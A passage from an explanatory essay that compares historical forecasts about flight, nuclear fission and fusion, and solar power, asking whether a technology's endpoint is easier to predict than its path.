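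Wells was less accurate about how people would use flight. In a footnote he doubted that it would ever seriously change transport or communication, partly because people are land animals prone to airsickness. He pictured the air fighters of 1950 as winged craft that would hang from rows of gasbags, sink by contracting them, and ram each other with sharp steel prows. But he also expected armies to take up flying at once, direct their guns from the air, fight for command of the sky and bomb the enemy's rear, all of which they had done by 1918.

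In the same chapter on war, Wells was scornful about submarines. He could not imagine one doing anything except suffocate its crew and sink, and he thought people exaggerated the threat to merchant shipping. German submarines sank around 5,000 merchant ships in the First World War. Working submarines already existed when he wrote, so they were known to be physically possible, but he misjudged how useful they would become.

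### Airships

Newcomb thought that if people were ever to travel by air with existing knowledge, they should look to the airship. Airships benefit from size, because doubling an airship's dimensions gives it eight times the lift but only four times the resistance at a given speed. According to the Royal Aeronautical Society's *George Cayley*, Cayley had outlined powered airships that could lift 50 tons. Chanute wrote in March 1904, in a passage reprinted by Today in Science History, that an airship as big as Count Zeppelin's first ought to reach 30 miles an hour or more.

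They were right that such machines could work. The *Hindenburg*, which entered service in 1936, was 804 feet long, could lift more than 200 tons, and crossed the Atlantic at over twice the speed of an ocean liner. But airships never became the normal way to fly. The British airship *R101* crashed in France on its way to India in 1930, killing 48 people, and the *Hindenburg* burned in New Jersey in 1937, killing 36. Replacing hydrogen with helium removed the risk of fire but did not protect airships from storms. The helium-filled US Navy airship *Akron* crashed in a storm in 1933, killing 73.

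Safer airships would still have been slow. The power needed to push an airship through the air rises with the cube of its speed, so doubling the *Hindenburg*'s speed would have required about eight times the engine power. Airliners in 1936 already flew twice as fast. By the summer of 1939, flying boats were carrying passengers across the Atlantic in about a day, less than half the airship's time.

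Newcomb foresaw much of this in 1901. He estimated that an airship would have to be a thousand times as bulky as a train carrying the same load and would meet a hundred times the resistance, so he did not expect airships to carry passengers and freight under ordinary conditions. He was right about their commercial prospects, but he misjudged whether aeroplanes could work.

### Supersonic airliners

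Military pilots had been flying faster than sound since 1947, so nobody in the 1960s doubted that supersonic flight was possible. Airliners had also been getting faster for years, as Invention & Technology's *Going Nowhere Fast* recounts, and manufacturers expected the trend to continue. In 1961, according to AirVectors, Douglas Aircraft forecast a market for hundreds of airliners flying at three times the speed of sound.

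*The Supersonic Transport*, a 1967 paper by Powers and Power from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), put the potential market at up to 1,200 aircraft by 1990. Boeing would build a 300-seat airliner with a cruising speed of 1,786 miles an hour, fly a prototype by the end of 1970 and have the aircraft ready for airlines before the end of 1974. The government would invest about $1.2 billion and recover it by the 300th delivery. Congress cut off funding in 1971, before Boeing had finished a prototype.

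European sales expectations for Concorde, the Anglo-French airliner, were lower but still far above the 14 aircraft that airlines put into service. Aviation Week's *Concorde Prototypes In Production (1967)* (2015) reports that officials projected 350 sales by 1980, or up to 40 percent fewer if the sonic boom kept it from flying supersonically over land.

Forecasters repeated the mistake in the 1990s. The National Academies reported two industry forecasts from 1996, of 925 and 1,270 supersonic airliners through 2025, even though both assumed that the aircraft would slow down over populated land. NASA's programme to develop the technology ended in 1999.

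| Forecast | Expected | Entered airline service |
|---|---|---|
| Powers and Power, 1967: American supersonic airliners by 1990 | Up to 1,200 | 0 |
| Concorde's makers, 1967: sales by 1980 | 350, or about 210 with limits over land | 14 |
| Industry forecasts, 1996: new supersonic airliners through 2025 | 925 to 1,270 | 0 |

Noise is the usual explanation for the error in supersonic airliner forecasts, but it can't explain all of it. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, and other countries had similar rules. The problem was known by 1964, when the government subjected Oklahoma City to more than 1,200 sonic booms and about a quarter of residents told interviewers they could not learn to live with them. Powers and Power compared a boom to a clap of thunder and thought people would come to accept it as they accept a car backfiring. Concorde's makers, however, had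 allowed for limits over land, and their lower forecast of 210 aircraft was still 15 times too high.

The big American airlines Pan Am and TWA dropped their options to buy Concorde in January 1973, before the price of oil roughly quadrupled in 1973–74 and before the US ban took effect. They probably saw the ban coming, but they had also compared the operating costs, and Concorde burned about three times as much fuel per passenger-mile as a Boeing 747. Around 1970 the Aerospace Industries Association, the manufacturers' trade group, was still arguing that the American supersonic airliner would be twice as productive as a jumbo jet. It measured productivity as seats multiplied by speed, which leaves out fuel.

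Boeing expected the 747 to lose its passengers to supersonic aircraft. According to FlightGlobal, Boeing's engineers made the main deck wide enough for two shipping containers side by side because they thought the plane would end up carrying freight. The company eventually built 1,574 of the planes, mostly for passengers.

No supersonic airliner has carried paying passengers since Concorde retired in 2003. In 2019 IDA, a non-profit research organisation that advises the US government, reviewed plans by three companies, Aerion, Spike and Boom, for supersonic aircraft with 12 to 55 seats. Aerion closed in 2021. Boom's small test aircraft broke the sound barrier in January 2025, and in June President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban on supersonic flight over land. Demand is still hard to estimate separately from an aircraft's design. *Design of Low-Boom Supersonic Transports* (Li, Geiselhart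 and colleagues, 2025) uses a model that estimates how many passengers a particular aircraft might attract from its characteristics.

### An aircraft in every garage

In 1933 Eugene Vidal, who ran the US government's office for civil aviation, proposed an aeroplane that would cost $700, about as much as a car. None of the designs that followed came close to that price. Henry Ford had built a tiny single-seater in the 1920s but dropped it after his test pilot died in a crash in 1928. In 1940 he still predicted a combination of aeroplane and car. Two years later the helicopter designer Igor Sikorsky told magazine readers that they would commute by helicopter after the war.

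Many people in the industry expected returning military pilots to buy aircraft as readily as cars, and some forecasts were for hundreds of thousands of private aircraft within a decade. American factories built about 35,000 light aircraft in 1946 and only about 3,500 in 1949. The United States now has roughly 200,000 aircraft outside the airlines and the armed forces, including business jets, compared with more than 250 million road vehicles.

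Safety was an obstacle as well as price. This kind of flying in the United States has about one fatal accident per 100,000 hours. American roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, or one every 2.8 million hours at 30 miles an hour. An hour in a small aircraft is therefore more than 25 times as dangerous as an hour in a car. The pilot also needs weeks of training, decent weather and suitable places to take off and land. Scheduled helicopters seemed to solve some of these problems. New York Airways flew passengers from the roof of the Pan Am Building to the city's airports until 1977, when the landing gear of a parked helicopter collapsed and its rotor blades killed five people.

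The current attempt at a personal aircraft is electric and takes off vertically on several small rotors. It should be quieter than a helicopter and cheaper to run. In 2017 Uber planned to start selling rides in Dallas and Los Angeles by 2023, but it gave its air-taxi division to the manufacturer Joby in 2020. The German developers Lilium and Volocopter both filed for insolvency in late 2024. China certified a pilotless two-seater from EHang in 2023, but the FAA had not certified any electric air taxi by the start of 2026.

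Even if air taxis succeed, they won't fulfil the old forecast, because passengers will buy a ride and leave the flying to a professional or a computer. A few companies sell electric aircraft for people to fly themselves. Pivotal's single-seater went on sale in 2024 for about $190,000. American regulations let owners fly it without a pilot's licence but forbid flights over built-up areas, which rules out most commutes.

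### Which forecasters also got the path right

| Forecast | Kind of claim | Endpoint | Path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley, 1809: families will travel by air | Feasibility and adoption | Right | Broad design right, timing wrong |
| Wilbur Wright, 1900–01: people can fly | Feasibility | Right | Date wrong |
| Wells, 1901: an aeroplane will fly, probably by 1950 | Feasibility | Right | Date limit met, fighter design wrong |
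| Wells, 1901: flight will not change transport | Adoption | Wrong | Same book, same path |
| Newcomb, 1901–03: no practical flying machine without a great discovery | Feasibility | Wrong | Wrong |
| Powers and Power, 1967: up to 1,200 supersonic airliners | Adoption | Wrong | Wrong |
| Concorde's makers, 1967: 350 sales | Adoption | Wrong | Builders and speed right, dates late |
| Vidal, 1933: a mass-market aeroplane | Adoption | Wrong | Price wrong |

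Cayley, Wilbur Wright and, on a generous reading, Wells support the claim that endpoints are easier to forecast. They were right that people would fly and wrong about much of how or when. Concorde's makers come closest to a counterexample, because they correctly described a working airliner, its speed and who would build it, but were wrong about how many anyone would buy. Even so, they were only partly right about the path, since they expected the first flight in February 1968 and it took place in March 1969. The three supporting cases are weak evidence, both because forecasters like these are the ones people remember and because, if each case were equally likely to go either way, all three would favour the claim one time in eight.

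The feasibility claims did better than the adoption claims, although Newcomb, an able scientist, got feasibility wrong only weeks before the Wrights' first flight. Cayley made the only successful adoption claim in the table. He predicted that families would travel by air, without specifying the vehicle. People who forecast fleets of supersonic airliners or an aeroplane for every household also had to be right about the vehicle, including its fuel costs, noise and accident rate.

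## Nuclear energy: the chain reaction and the power it was expected to supply

Cayley could calculate how powerful an engine a flying machine would need, but the first people to forecast atomic energy had no idea how to release it. They knew roughly how much of it there was, and they were right that people would release it. Later forecasters had working reactors to study, but were badly wrong about how much electricity reactors would supply.

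### Soddy's forecast and Wells's dates

In 1901 the chemist Frederick Soddy and the physicist Ernest Rutherford, working in Montreal, discovered that thorium turns into another element by itself. French measurements soon showed that such changes release about a million times as much energy as any chemical reaction in the same weight of material. By 1903 the two men had concluded that the energy came from inside the atom, and that ordinary elements probably held similar amounts.

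*From Alchemy to Atomic War* (Sclove, 1989) describes how Soddy, in public lectures in 1908, imagined people using atomic energy to thaw the poles and make deserts habitable. They would first have to learn to speed up radioactive decay, and he admitted that "we have no hint of how even to begin the quest". In *The Interpretation of Radium* (1909), the book of those lectures, he called control of this energy a legitimate hope but "no doubt, far off". By 1915 he was warning audiences that the more likely result was mass destruction by atomic weapons, though he didn't know when (Sclove, 1989). The Spectator (1920) quoted him as saying it was "unlikely, but not impossible" that the discovery would come almost at once.

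Soddy was therefore confident about the endpoint and vague about the date, but his reasons were weaker than Cayley's. He argued mainly from the past success of science, reasoning that chemists had learned to take compounds apart and put them together, so one day they would do the same with elements. He also speculated that an ancient civilisation had mastered atomic energy and then lost it, and Sclove thinks this helped sustain Soddy's confidence. The physical evidence was discouraging, because radium decayed at the same rate whatever anyone did to it.

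H. G. Wells, who had doubted that flight would change transport, based his novel *The World Set Free* (1914) on Soddy's book. In the novel, a scientist releases atomic energy from a speck of bismuth in 1933, atomic engines enter industry in 1953, and a war fought with atomic bombs begins in 1956. Two of these dates were close to those of real events. Irène and Frédéric Joliot-Curie announced in January 1934 that they had made ordinary elements radioactive, and a Soviet power station began supplying nuclear electricity in 1954. But Wells was writing fiction and wasn't attached to his dates. In a 1921 preface he wrote that 1956, "or for that matter 2056", might be soon enough for the release of atomic energy. His bombs were also very different from the real ones. Airmen drop them over the side by hand, and they go on exploding for weeks.

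### Rutherford's "moonshine"

On 11 September 1933, Rutherford reviewed 25 years of research on the atom at a scientific meeting in Leicester. According to Nature's report, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), he warned that hopes of getting power from such research were "the merest moonshine".

The Times printed a longer version of Rutherford's remarks, which Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) reproduces. He was discussing John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton's new experiments, which split light atoms by firing protons at them. He said that a proton might release much more energy than it brought, but that on average the process would lose energy. He was right. A lithium nucleus releases about 17 million electronvolts when it splits, or 34 times the energy of a proton accelerated through 500,000 volts. To break even, one proton in 34 would have had to split a nucleus, but only about one in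 a hundred million did.

Rutherford's doubts went beyond this method. An editorial note in Szilard's *Reminiscences* (1968) quotes another version of his remarks, in which he doubted that people would ever control atomic energy well enough for it to have commercial value. However, the historian John Jenkin argues that Rutherford knew neutrons might offer a way and played down the prospect because he feared a new weapon. If Jenkin is right, the remark is poor evidence of what Rutherford expected. In the same review, according to Nature, Rutherford expected the neutron to be a very powerful tool for research.

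### Szilard's search for an element

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had just fled Germany, read about the speech in a London newspaper. He had read Wells's novel the year before and taken it as fiction. By his own account he was crossing Southampton Row when he saw how to avoid Rutherford's problem. Nuclei repel protons because both have a positive charge, but a neutron has no charge and can enter easily. If some element emitted two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could release four, and so on. Starting from a single neutron, about 80 doublings would split every atom in a kilogram of uranium.

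Some neutrons escape through the surface before they hit anything. A bigger lump has less surface relative to its volume, so it loses a smaller share of its neutrons. A chain reaction therefore needs a minimum amount of material, called the critical mass.

Szilard didn't know of any element that behaved this way. His first candidate was beryllium. According to the published masses, a beryllium nucleus weighed more than two helium nuclei and a neutron put together, so it should have been able to break into those pieces and release energy. He supposed that it needed a neutron to set it off. The physicist Hans Bethe later discovered that the published mass of helium was wrong. By modern figures, the pieces weigh 9.0139 atomic mass units and beryllium weighs 9.0122, so breaking it up takes energy. An error of one part in 5,000 in helium's mass is enough to reverse the answer.

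In March 1934 he began applying for patents on a chain reaction. He assigned the relevant one to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, because he thought a chain reaction could cause violent explosions. The historian Alex Wellerstein went through it on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog and found it rather confused. One of Szilard's proposals needed a "double neutron", two neutrons stuck together:

carbon-12 + double neutron → carbon-13 + neutron

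beryllium-9 + neutron → beryllium-8 + double neutron

Each cycle ends with as many particles as it began with, so even if double neutrons lasted long enough to do this, the reaction would continue without growing. Szilard also suggested that beryllium might turn one neutron into two separate ones. That reaction would multiply the neutrons, but each step uses up 1.67 million electronvolts of energy.

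Wellerstein concludes that Szilard had not described a bomb, or really even a reactor, and that people in 1934 could reasonably have dismissed his idea. One of Wellerstein's readers thought this harsh, since Rutherford had proposed double neutrons in 1920. In an early draft, Szilard had named uranium and thorium as elements that might break up and release energy. They were the right elements, but he did not know that they could split in two, and he left the passage out of the final version.

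Leo Szilard next wanted to test all 92 elements, including uranium. The work was tedious, so he planned to hire someone to do it, but the chemist Chaim Weizmann tried and failed to find him the £2,000 he needed. In Rome in 1934, Enrico Fermi's group bombarded uranium with neutrons and split some of its atoms without realising it.

That summer Szilard borrowed radium from a London hospital. He and T. A. Chalmers, a physicist there, used the radium's gamma rays to knock neutrons out of beryllium. This gave Szilard a source of slow neutrons but no chain reaction.

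His last candidate was indium. It has two natural isotopes, but after neutron bombardment it decayed at three different rates, which might have meant that neutrons were splitting off more neutrons. In 1938 he showed that the decay rates could be explained without this, because some of the indium nuclei were only in an excited state. On 21 December he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he couldn't make the process work.

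### The step he had not foreseen

That same month in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium bombarded with neutrons produced barium, an element little more than half as heavy. The uranium nucleus was splitting into two large pieces. Szilard had instead been looking for a nucleus that would lose a neutron or two but stay otherwise much the same. Almost nobody else had expected fission either, although the chemist Ida Noddack had suggested something like it in 1934.

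When Szilard heard the news of fission in January 1939, he saw at once why the pieces should give off neutrons. Heavy nuclei need more neutrons per proton than lighter ones do. A nucleus of uranium-235 that has absorbed a neutron contains 144 neutrons. If it splits into barium and krypton, the common forms of those elements need only 82 and 48, which leaves 14 too many. Most of these later turn into protons, but two or three usually fly out straight away. In *America 1938 through November 1940*, Szilard recalled his reaction as "H.G. Wells, here we come!" He telegraphed the Admiralty to ask it to keep the patent.

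He then borrowed $2,000, rented a gram of radium and had a block of beryllium sent from England. The beryllium had failed as a fuel, but it was ideal for this test because it gave slow neutrons, so any fast ones had to come from the uranium. On 3 March, at Columbia University in New York, he and Walter Zinn detected the fast neutrons within an afternoon.

Even then, Szilard and Fermi first believed, wrongly, that ordinary water and natural uranium would sustain a chain reaction. A visiting physicist, George Placzek, pointed out the mistake, and Szilard turned to graphite. Fermi's graphite reactor in Chicago started up in December 1942, and the first bomb test followed in July 1945.

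Soddy's endpoint therefore came true, but it depended on facts that he couldn't have known. If each fission released only one neutron, no chain reaction would be possible in uranium, however much energy its atoms held. Before 1939 nobody could say whether physics permitted a chain reaction in any element, and even Szilard, who had the best reasons to believe in one, had given up. The endpoint was therefore not yet an "easy call" in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense.

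### Fermi's 10 per cent

Szilard wanted physicists to keep the possibility of a chain reaction secret from Germany. His colleague Isidor Rabi took the message to Fermi, who answered "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi went to ask why, Fermi said a chain reaction was a remote possibility, by which he meant 10 per cent. Rabi replied that 10 per cent isn't remote "if it means that we may die of it".

Yudkowsky and Soares draw two lessons from the story in *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a page in their book's online supplement. The first is that a person can sometimes see that a technology is possible before everyone else does, and so know that drastic change is coming. The second is that even a great expert's first intuitions about drastic change are unreliable. They ask what physical argument Fermi could have had for his intuition.

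Yudkowsky and Soares go straight from Szilard's idea in 1933 to a conversation with Fermi in early 1939, after the discovery of fission. By then Fermi had thought of the chain reaction independently and discussed it at a meeting in Washington. He doubted that fission released enough neutrons, which nobody had yet measured. Yudkowsky and Soares also write that Fermi lost the argument about secrecy. In Szilard's account, Fermi agreed to wait, but after a French group published its results, the head of physics at Columbia decided that the Americans should publish too. The American papers appeared in April 1939.

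Michael Aird, a researcher on existential risk, examined these stories in 2020, when Yudkowsky and the philosopher Toby Ord were using them to show that confident dismissals by experts deserve little trust. Ord had stressed how quickly Szilard's idea followed Rutherford's speech. Aird replied that the timing was less of a coincidence than it looked, because the speech had provoked the idea. He also noted that 10 per cent may have been a sensible estimate, since events with a 10 per cent chance happen one time in ten. And people looking for experts' mistakes had chosen the examples. A search of all history will find a few spectacular errors whether experts are usually right or usually wrong, so finding them is weak evidence of either.

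One commenter answered that the link between Rutherford's speech and the discovery makes technology look even less predictable, since Rutherford could hardly have expected his dismissal to have that effect. Another replied that, whatever the exact figure, Fermi considered a chain reaction unlikely less than four years before he produced one. Both replies are fair, but they also count against the claim that endpoints are easier to forecast, because Fermi was unsure, and Rutherford apparently wrong, about whether the technology was possible at all.

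### "Too cheap to meter"

When Szilard heard of fission, he thought that nuclear power would cost too much but feared that bombs might be possible, according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US Energy Department history. He set out these thoughts in a letter to the financier Lewis Strauss.

By 1954 Strauss chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which built nuclear weapons and promoted nuclear power. That September he told a meeting of science writers that their children would probably have electricity "too cheap to meter". He also predicted much longer lives and an end to great famines.

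Defenders of the nuclear industry have argued since at least 1980 that Strauss meant fusion, the joining of light nuclei, which the AEC was then studying in secret. Thomas Wellock, the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, investigated this claim for the NRC's *Too Cheap to Meter* and found nothing in Strauss's papers to support it. The rest of the speech dealt with fission. A few days later, reporters asked Strauss about the phrase and about commercial power from "atomic piles", meaning fission reactors. He answered that cheap power might be close and that he hoped to live to see it. When he announced the fusion programme in August 1955, he called fusion power a "very long range" prospect.

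Strauss had told the science writers that he was speaking for himself. The power companies disliked the slogan, and the president of Cleveland's electricity company called it a myth because fuel made up so little of a customer's bill. If fuel accounts for a quarter of the bill, free fuel cuts the bill by only a quarter, because the customer still has to pay for the power station, the wires and the staff. A kilogram of uranium-235 releases more than two million times as much energy as a kilogram of coal, but this can lower only the fuel part of the bill.

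### A thousand reactors

The AEC's official projections were at first more modest than Strauss's speech. In a 1962 report to President Kennedy, the commission expected the United States to have about 40 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 1980 and to get half its electricity from nuclear power by the end of the century. (A large reactor supplies about one gigawatt.) Utilities then began ordering reactors much faster than the commission had expected, and it raised its projections.

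| Projection made | For the year | Expected in the US | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 1980 | 40 GW | about 52 GW |
| 1967 | 1980 | about 150 GW | about 52 GW |
| 1962 | 2000 | half of all electricity | about a fifth |
| Early 1970s | 2000 | more than 1,000 GW | about 98 GW |

The projection from the early 1970s was too high by a factor of more than ten. It even exceeded the total capacity of all American power stations in 2000, about 810 gigawatts. Nuclear capacity has barely changed since then.

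Part of the error came from overestimating demand. Americans had been doubling their use of electricity about every ten years, and at that rate they would have used more than six times as much in 2000 as in 1973, but they used about twice as much. But slow demand doesn't explain why nuclear power supplied a fifth of the electricity instead of half. A 1984 study for Congress, quoted in the National Academies' *Nuclear Power* (1992), also blamed very high construction costs, operating problems, growing regulation and public opposition. It added that some utilities had built and run reactors at acceptable cost.

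New American reactor orders had dried up about five years before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, as the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights points out in *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance*. People often blame the accident for the lack of orders, but it came too late to be the cause, though it probably made a recovery harder.

In France, by contrast, the state-owned utility built dozens of similar reactors after the 1973 oil crisis, and by 2000 they supplied about three-quarters of the country's electricity. A forecast of half would have been too low for France and far too high for the United States, though both countries used much the same type of reactor. To get the share right, a forecaster had to predict what governments and utilities would do.

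### How light water won

The light-water reactor, which uses ordinary water both to cool the fuel and to slow the neutrons, now provides about nine-tenths of the world's nuclear capacity. Britain and France began with gas-cooled reactors, and Canada developed a design using heavy water, whose hydrogen atoms each carry an extra neutron. In the first years of civilian nuclear power, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate.

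Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, explains the success of light water reactors with Arthur's theory of increasing returns, in which an early lead can settle which technology wins. The US Navy wanted a compact reactor for submarines and invested heavily in light water. When the government decided to build a civilian power station quickly, the Navy's design was the most advanced, so the Shippingport plant in Pennsylvania, which opened in 1957, used a version of it. American manufacturers then sold light water plants at a loss to encourage utilities to adopt them, and the government helped the manufacturers sell in Europe. With each plant, builders and operators learned more about light water, while the other designs fell further behind. In 1969, France abandoned its own gas-cooled design and adopted light water.

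A forecaster in 1955 could have correctly predicted that reactors would generate electricity and still have picked the wrong reactor design. The design that came to dominate did so in large part because it fit in a submarine, which has little to do with how cheaply a reactor generates power on land.

Cowan adds that many engineers and economists considered light water inferior to its rivals. That inferiority is harder to establish, because nobody can rerun the competition. Britain persisted with gas cooling, with poor results. Dungeness B, a gas-cooled station ordered in 1965, didn't produce electricity until 1983. This may be a sign that light water was the better technology, or gas-cooled reactors might have improved with as much practice, as the theory predicts. Either way, the early choice made a large difference to which reactors countries later bought.

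### Fusion within two decades

In August 1955, the same month Strauss called fusion power a very distant prospect, the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha opened a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva. He predicted that someone would find a way to release fusion energy under control "within the next two decades". He said this would solve the world's energy problems for good because the fuel would be as plentiful as the heavy hydrogen in the oceans.

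He had reasons for optimism. The Sun runs on fusion, and the United States had exploded a fusion device in 1952. Fission had gone from discovery to a working reactor in four years. But fusion requires forcing together nuclei that repel each other, which in a reactor takes temperatures above 100 million degrees. A fission reactor can run at ordinary furnace temperatures because nuclei don't repel neutrons.

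Bhabha's deadline passed in 1975. In 1997 the European experiment JET, near Oxford, briefly produced 16 megawatts of fusion power while using 24 megawatts to heat the fuel. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California released 3.15 megajoules from a fuel pellet by hitting it with 2.05 megajoules of laser light, although its lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid. By 2026, 71 years after Bhabha's prediction, no fusion plant was selling electricity. On a narrow reading, he was right that people could release fusion energy under control and wrong about the date. His claim that this would solve the world's energy problems is still unresolved.

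### Why the bomb was easier to forecast than the power station

The forecast of an atomic bomb needed only one success to come true. The American government feared that Germany would build one first, and it spent about $2 billion without asking whether a bomb was good value. It could also try several approaches at once. The Hiroshima bomb used uranium-235, and the Nagasaki bomb used plutonium, an element that nobody had made before 1940. A power station, by contrast, has to compete with coal and gas for decades at a price that customers will pay, and a forecast of a thousand reactors requires many stations to do this.

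Soddy's and Szilard's forecasts support the view that endpoints are easier to predict than paths, with reservations. Soddy said almost nothing about the path, so he had little to get wrong. Szilard did describe a path and was wrong about which elements would sustain a chain reaction, but he stopped believing in the endpoint just as the evidence for it arrived.

The AEC's 1962 report is a better counterexample than anything in the history of flight. On the size of the industry, the measure that mattered most, the commission's nearer forecast was much more accurate. It came fairly close on the nuclear capacity the country would have 18 years later, but missed badly on the share of electricity that nuclear power would eventually supply. The commission also got part of the path wrong, because it expected breeder reactors, which make more fuel than they use, to become important before the end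 of the century.

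## Solar power: a steady cost trend and repeated misses on deployment

In April 1954, Bell Laboratories showed reporters a silicon cell that turned about 6 percent of the sunlight falling on it into electricity. The New York Times reported the invention on its front page and suggested that it might eventually let people draw on the almost limitless energy of the sun. The cell showed that solar electricity was feasible, and the remaining obstacle was its price. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) put the 1956 price at $256 for each watt that a cell could produce in full sunlight. At that price, panels for a five-kilowatt rooftop system would have cost about $1.3 million, so the first practical use was on a satellite, in 1958.

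People still forecast a large role for solar. In 1964 the writer Isaac Asimov predicted that by 2014 the deserts of Arizona, the Negev and Kazakhstan would have big solar power stations. Arizona had several by then. He also expected nuclear fission to supply well over half of humanity's power, but in 2014 it supplied about a tenth of the world's electricity. In 1979 President Carter set a goal of getting 20 percent of American energy from the sun by 2000, counting dams, wind and firewood as solar. The total in 2000 was about 6 percent, and almost none of it came from solar panels.

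By 2025, solar panels were generating about 2,800 terawatt-hours a year, roughly as much as all the world's nuclear reactors. In *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026), pv magazine puts this at a little over 8 percent of the world's electricity, using figures from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises on energy. By the IEA's count, solar now has more installed capacity than any other source of electricity. But because panels produce nothing at night and little under cloud, they deliver on average about an eighth of their rated output. Whether solar has become a leading source of power therefore depends on whether one counts capacity or electricity generated.

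### The experience curve

By 2013 a watt of solar capacity cost 82 cents. Farmer and Lafond calculate that the price, adjusted for inflation, had fallen by a factor of about 2,330 since 1956. It had dropped by about 10 percent a year since 1980.

The usual way to describe such a fall is the *experience curve*, the regularity that unit cost falls by a roughly fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. Theodore Wright, an American aeronautical engineer, noticed it in aircraft factories and published it in 1936, so economists also call it Wright's law. As a formula,

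C = C₀(x/x₀)^(−b),

where C₀ is the cost when manufacturers have made x₀ units in total, C is the cost once they have made x, and b sets how steep the curve is. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). If cost falls by 20 percent per doubling, then 2^(−b) = 0.8 and b is about 0.32. After ten doublings, manufacturers have made 1,024 times as many units, and the cost is 0.8¹⁰ = 0.107, or 11 percent of what it was. For solar panels, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) gives a fall of about 23 percent per doubling, which leaves 7 percent after ten.

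The formula contains no dates, so to predict when solar will reach a given price, a forecaster also has to predict how fast people will build it. If cumulative production grows by 30 percent a year, it doubles every 2.6 years, and a 23 percent fall in cost per doubling is about 9 percent a year, close to what happened. While growth is this steady, the experience curve looks just like Moore's law, the better-known pattern of steady improvement over time in computer chips. If growth slows, the experience curve implies that costs will fall more slowly too.

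A large error in forecasting production leads to a much smaller error in forecasting cost. Someone who underestimates cumulative production by a factor of ten misses 3.3 doublings and so predicts a cost about 2.4 times too high.

The curve doesn't prove that experience causes the fall, since cheaper panels also sell better. Not all technologies follow such a curve. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the price of coal shows no long-term trend over 150 years, and nuclear electricity became two or three times as expensive.

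### What the IEA expected

The IEA publishes long-range scenarios every year in its *World Energy Outlook*. In the main scenario of the 2010 edition, the world reached 180 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2024. The world actually reached that level around January 2015, and by the end of 2024 it had more than ten times as much.

In a well-known graph, the energy researcher Auke Hoekstra plotted the agency's projections from successive editions together. Jonathan Koomey, another energy researcher, describes the graph in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*. Each year the agency raised its starting point to match the latest installations and projected that yearly additions would stay at about that level, but they grew.

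The agency's short-term market forecasts were also too low. In 2021 it expected additions to pass 160 gigawatts a year by 2022, according to PV Tech's *IEA upgrades renewables forecast as solar PV continues to break new records*. The IEA had just raised its growth forecast for wind and solar by another 25 percent, as Carbon Brief's *'Exceptional new normal'* (2021) reported. In 2023 it expected additions of a little over 300 gigawatts for 2024.

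| IEA forecast made | For the year | Expected additions | Installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2022 | just over 160 GW | about 244 GW |
| 2023 | 2024 | just over 300 GW | about 595 GW |
| October 2025 | 2025 | nearly 600 GW | 634 GW |
| October 2025 | 2026 | slightly below 2025 | 547 GW (IEA estimate, November 2026) |
| October 2025 | 2030 | nearly 700 GW | not yet known; the IEA now expects 632 GW |

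The installed figures for 2022 and 2024 are derived from counts by the trade association SolarPower Europe, reported in pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026). The association's counts are a little higher than the IEA's. For 2025 it counted 664 gigawatts, while the IEA first counted 605 and later revised this to 634. They differ partly because some analysts add up the rated output of the panels and others add up the smaller amount that the power stations can feed into the grid. But a counting difference of 5 or 10 percent doesn't explain a forecast that was too low by almost half.

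The 2025 forecasts come from pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025), and the latest from Øvrebø's *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (2026). The IEA now expects solar additions to fall by 14 percent in 2026, the first drop in more than a decade. It had forecast only a slight slowdown, partly because of policy changes in China.

The research firm BloombergNEF did worse. In December 2025 it forecast 649 gigawatts for 2026, and by the end of November 2026 it had cut this to 556, according to Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026). Nearly all of the cut was in China, which in June 2025 had stopped guaranteeing new solar farms a fixed price. New farms now have to sell at market prices, which collapse around midday in provinces with many solar panels. BloombergNEF's analysts wrote that most of their profession had seriously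 underestimated solar for nearly two decades, but that in 2026 the forecasts proved too optimistic.

### Why the projected lines were flat

The main scenario in the *Outlook* included only policies that governments had already adopted or announced. For years solar depended on subsidies, which usually have an end date or a spending limit. A model that applies these limits as written will show support running out, but governments often renewed their subsidies or other countries introduced new ones.

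Modellers also made cautious assumptions about the technology. Many energy models set a minimum cost for solar, or limited how quickly an industry could grow or how much intermittent power a grid could take. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) observe in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* that most such models have overestimated the cost of renewables and underestimated how fast they would be built.

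These two errors reinforce each other. If the world has 100 gigawatts of solar and adds a constant 20 a year, the first doubling takes five years, the second ten and the third twenty, so the experience curve predicts that the cost will fall more and more slowly. Solar then looks too expensive to build at more than 20 gigawatts a year, which seems to confirm the forecast of constant additions. If capacity instead grows by 30 percent a year, it doubles every 2.6 years and the cost keeps falling at a steady rate.

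The IEA has long replied that its scenarios are not forecasts. They show where a given set of policies would lead, partly so that governments can change course, so a scenario hasn't failed if governments then adopt stronger policies. This defence is reasonable for any single edition but less convincing for a long run of editions that missed in the same direction. pv magazine describes a study of every *Outlook* from 1993 to 2022, which found that the projections of total energy demand were largely accurate while those for solar were far too low, although both depended on assumptions about policy. The defence also doesn't cover the agency's market reports, which it presents as forecasts.

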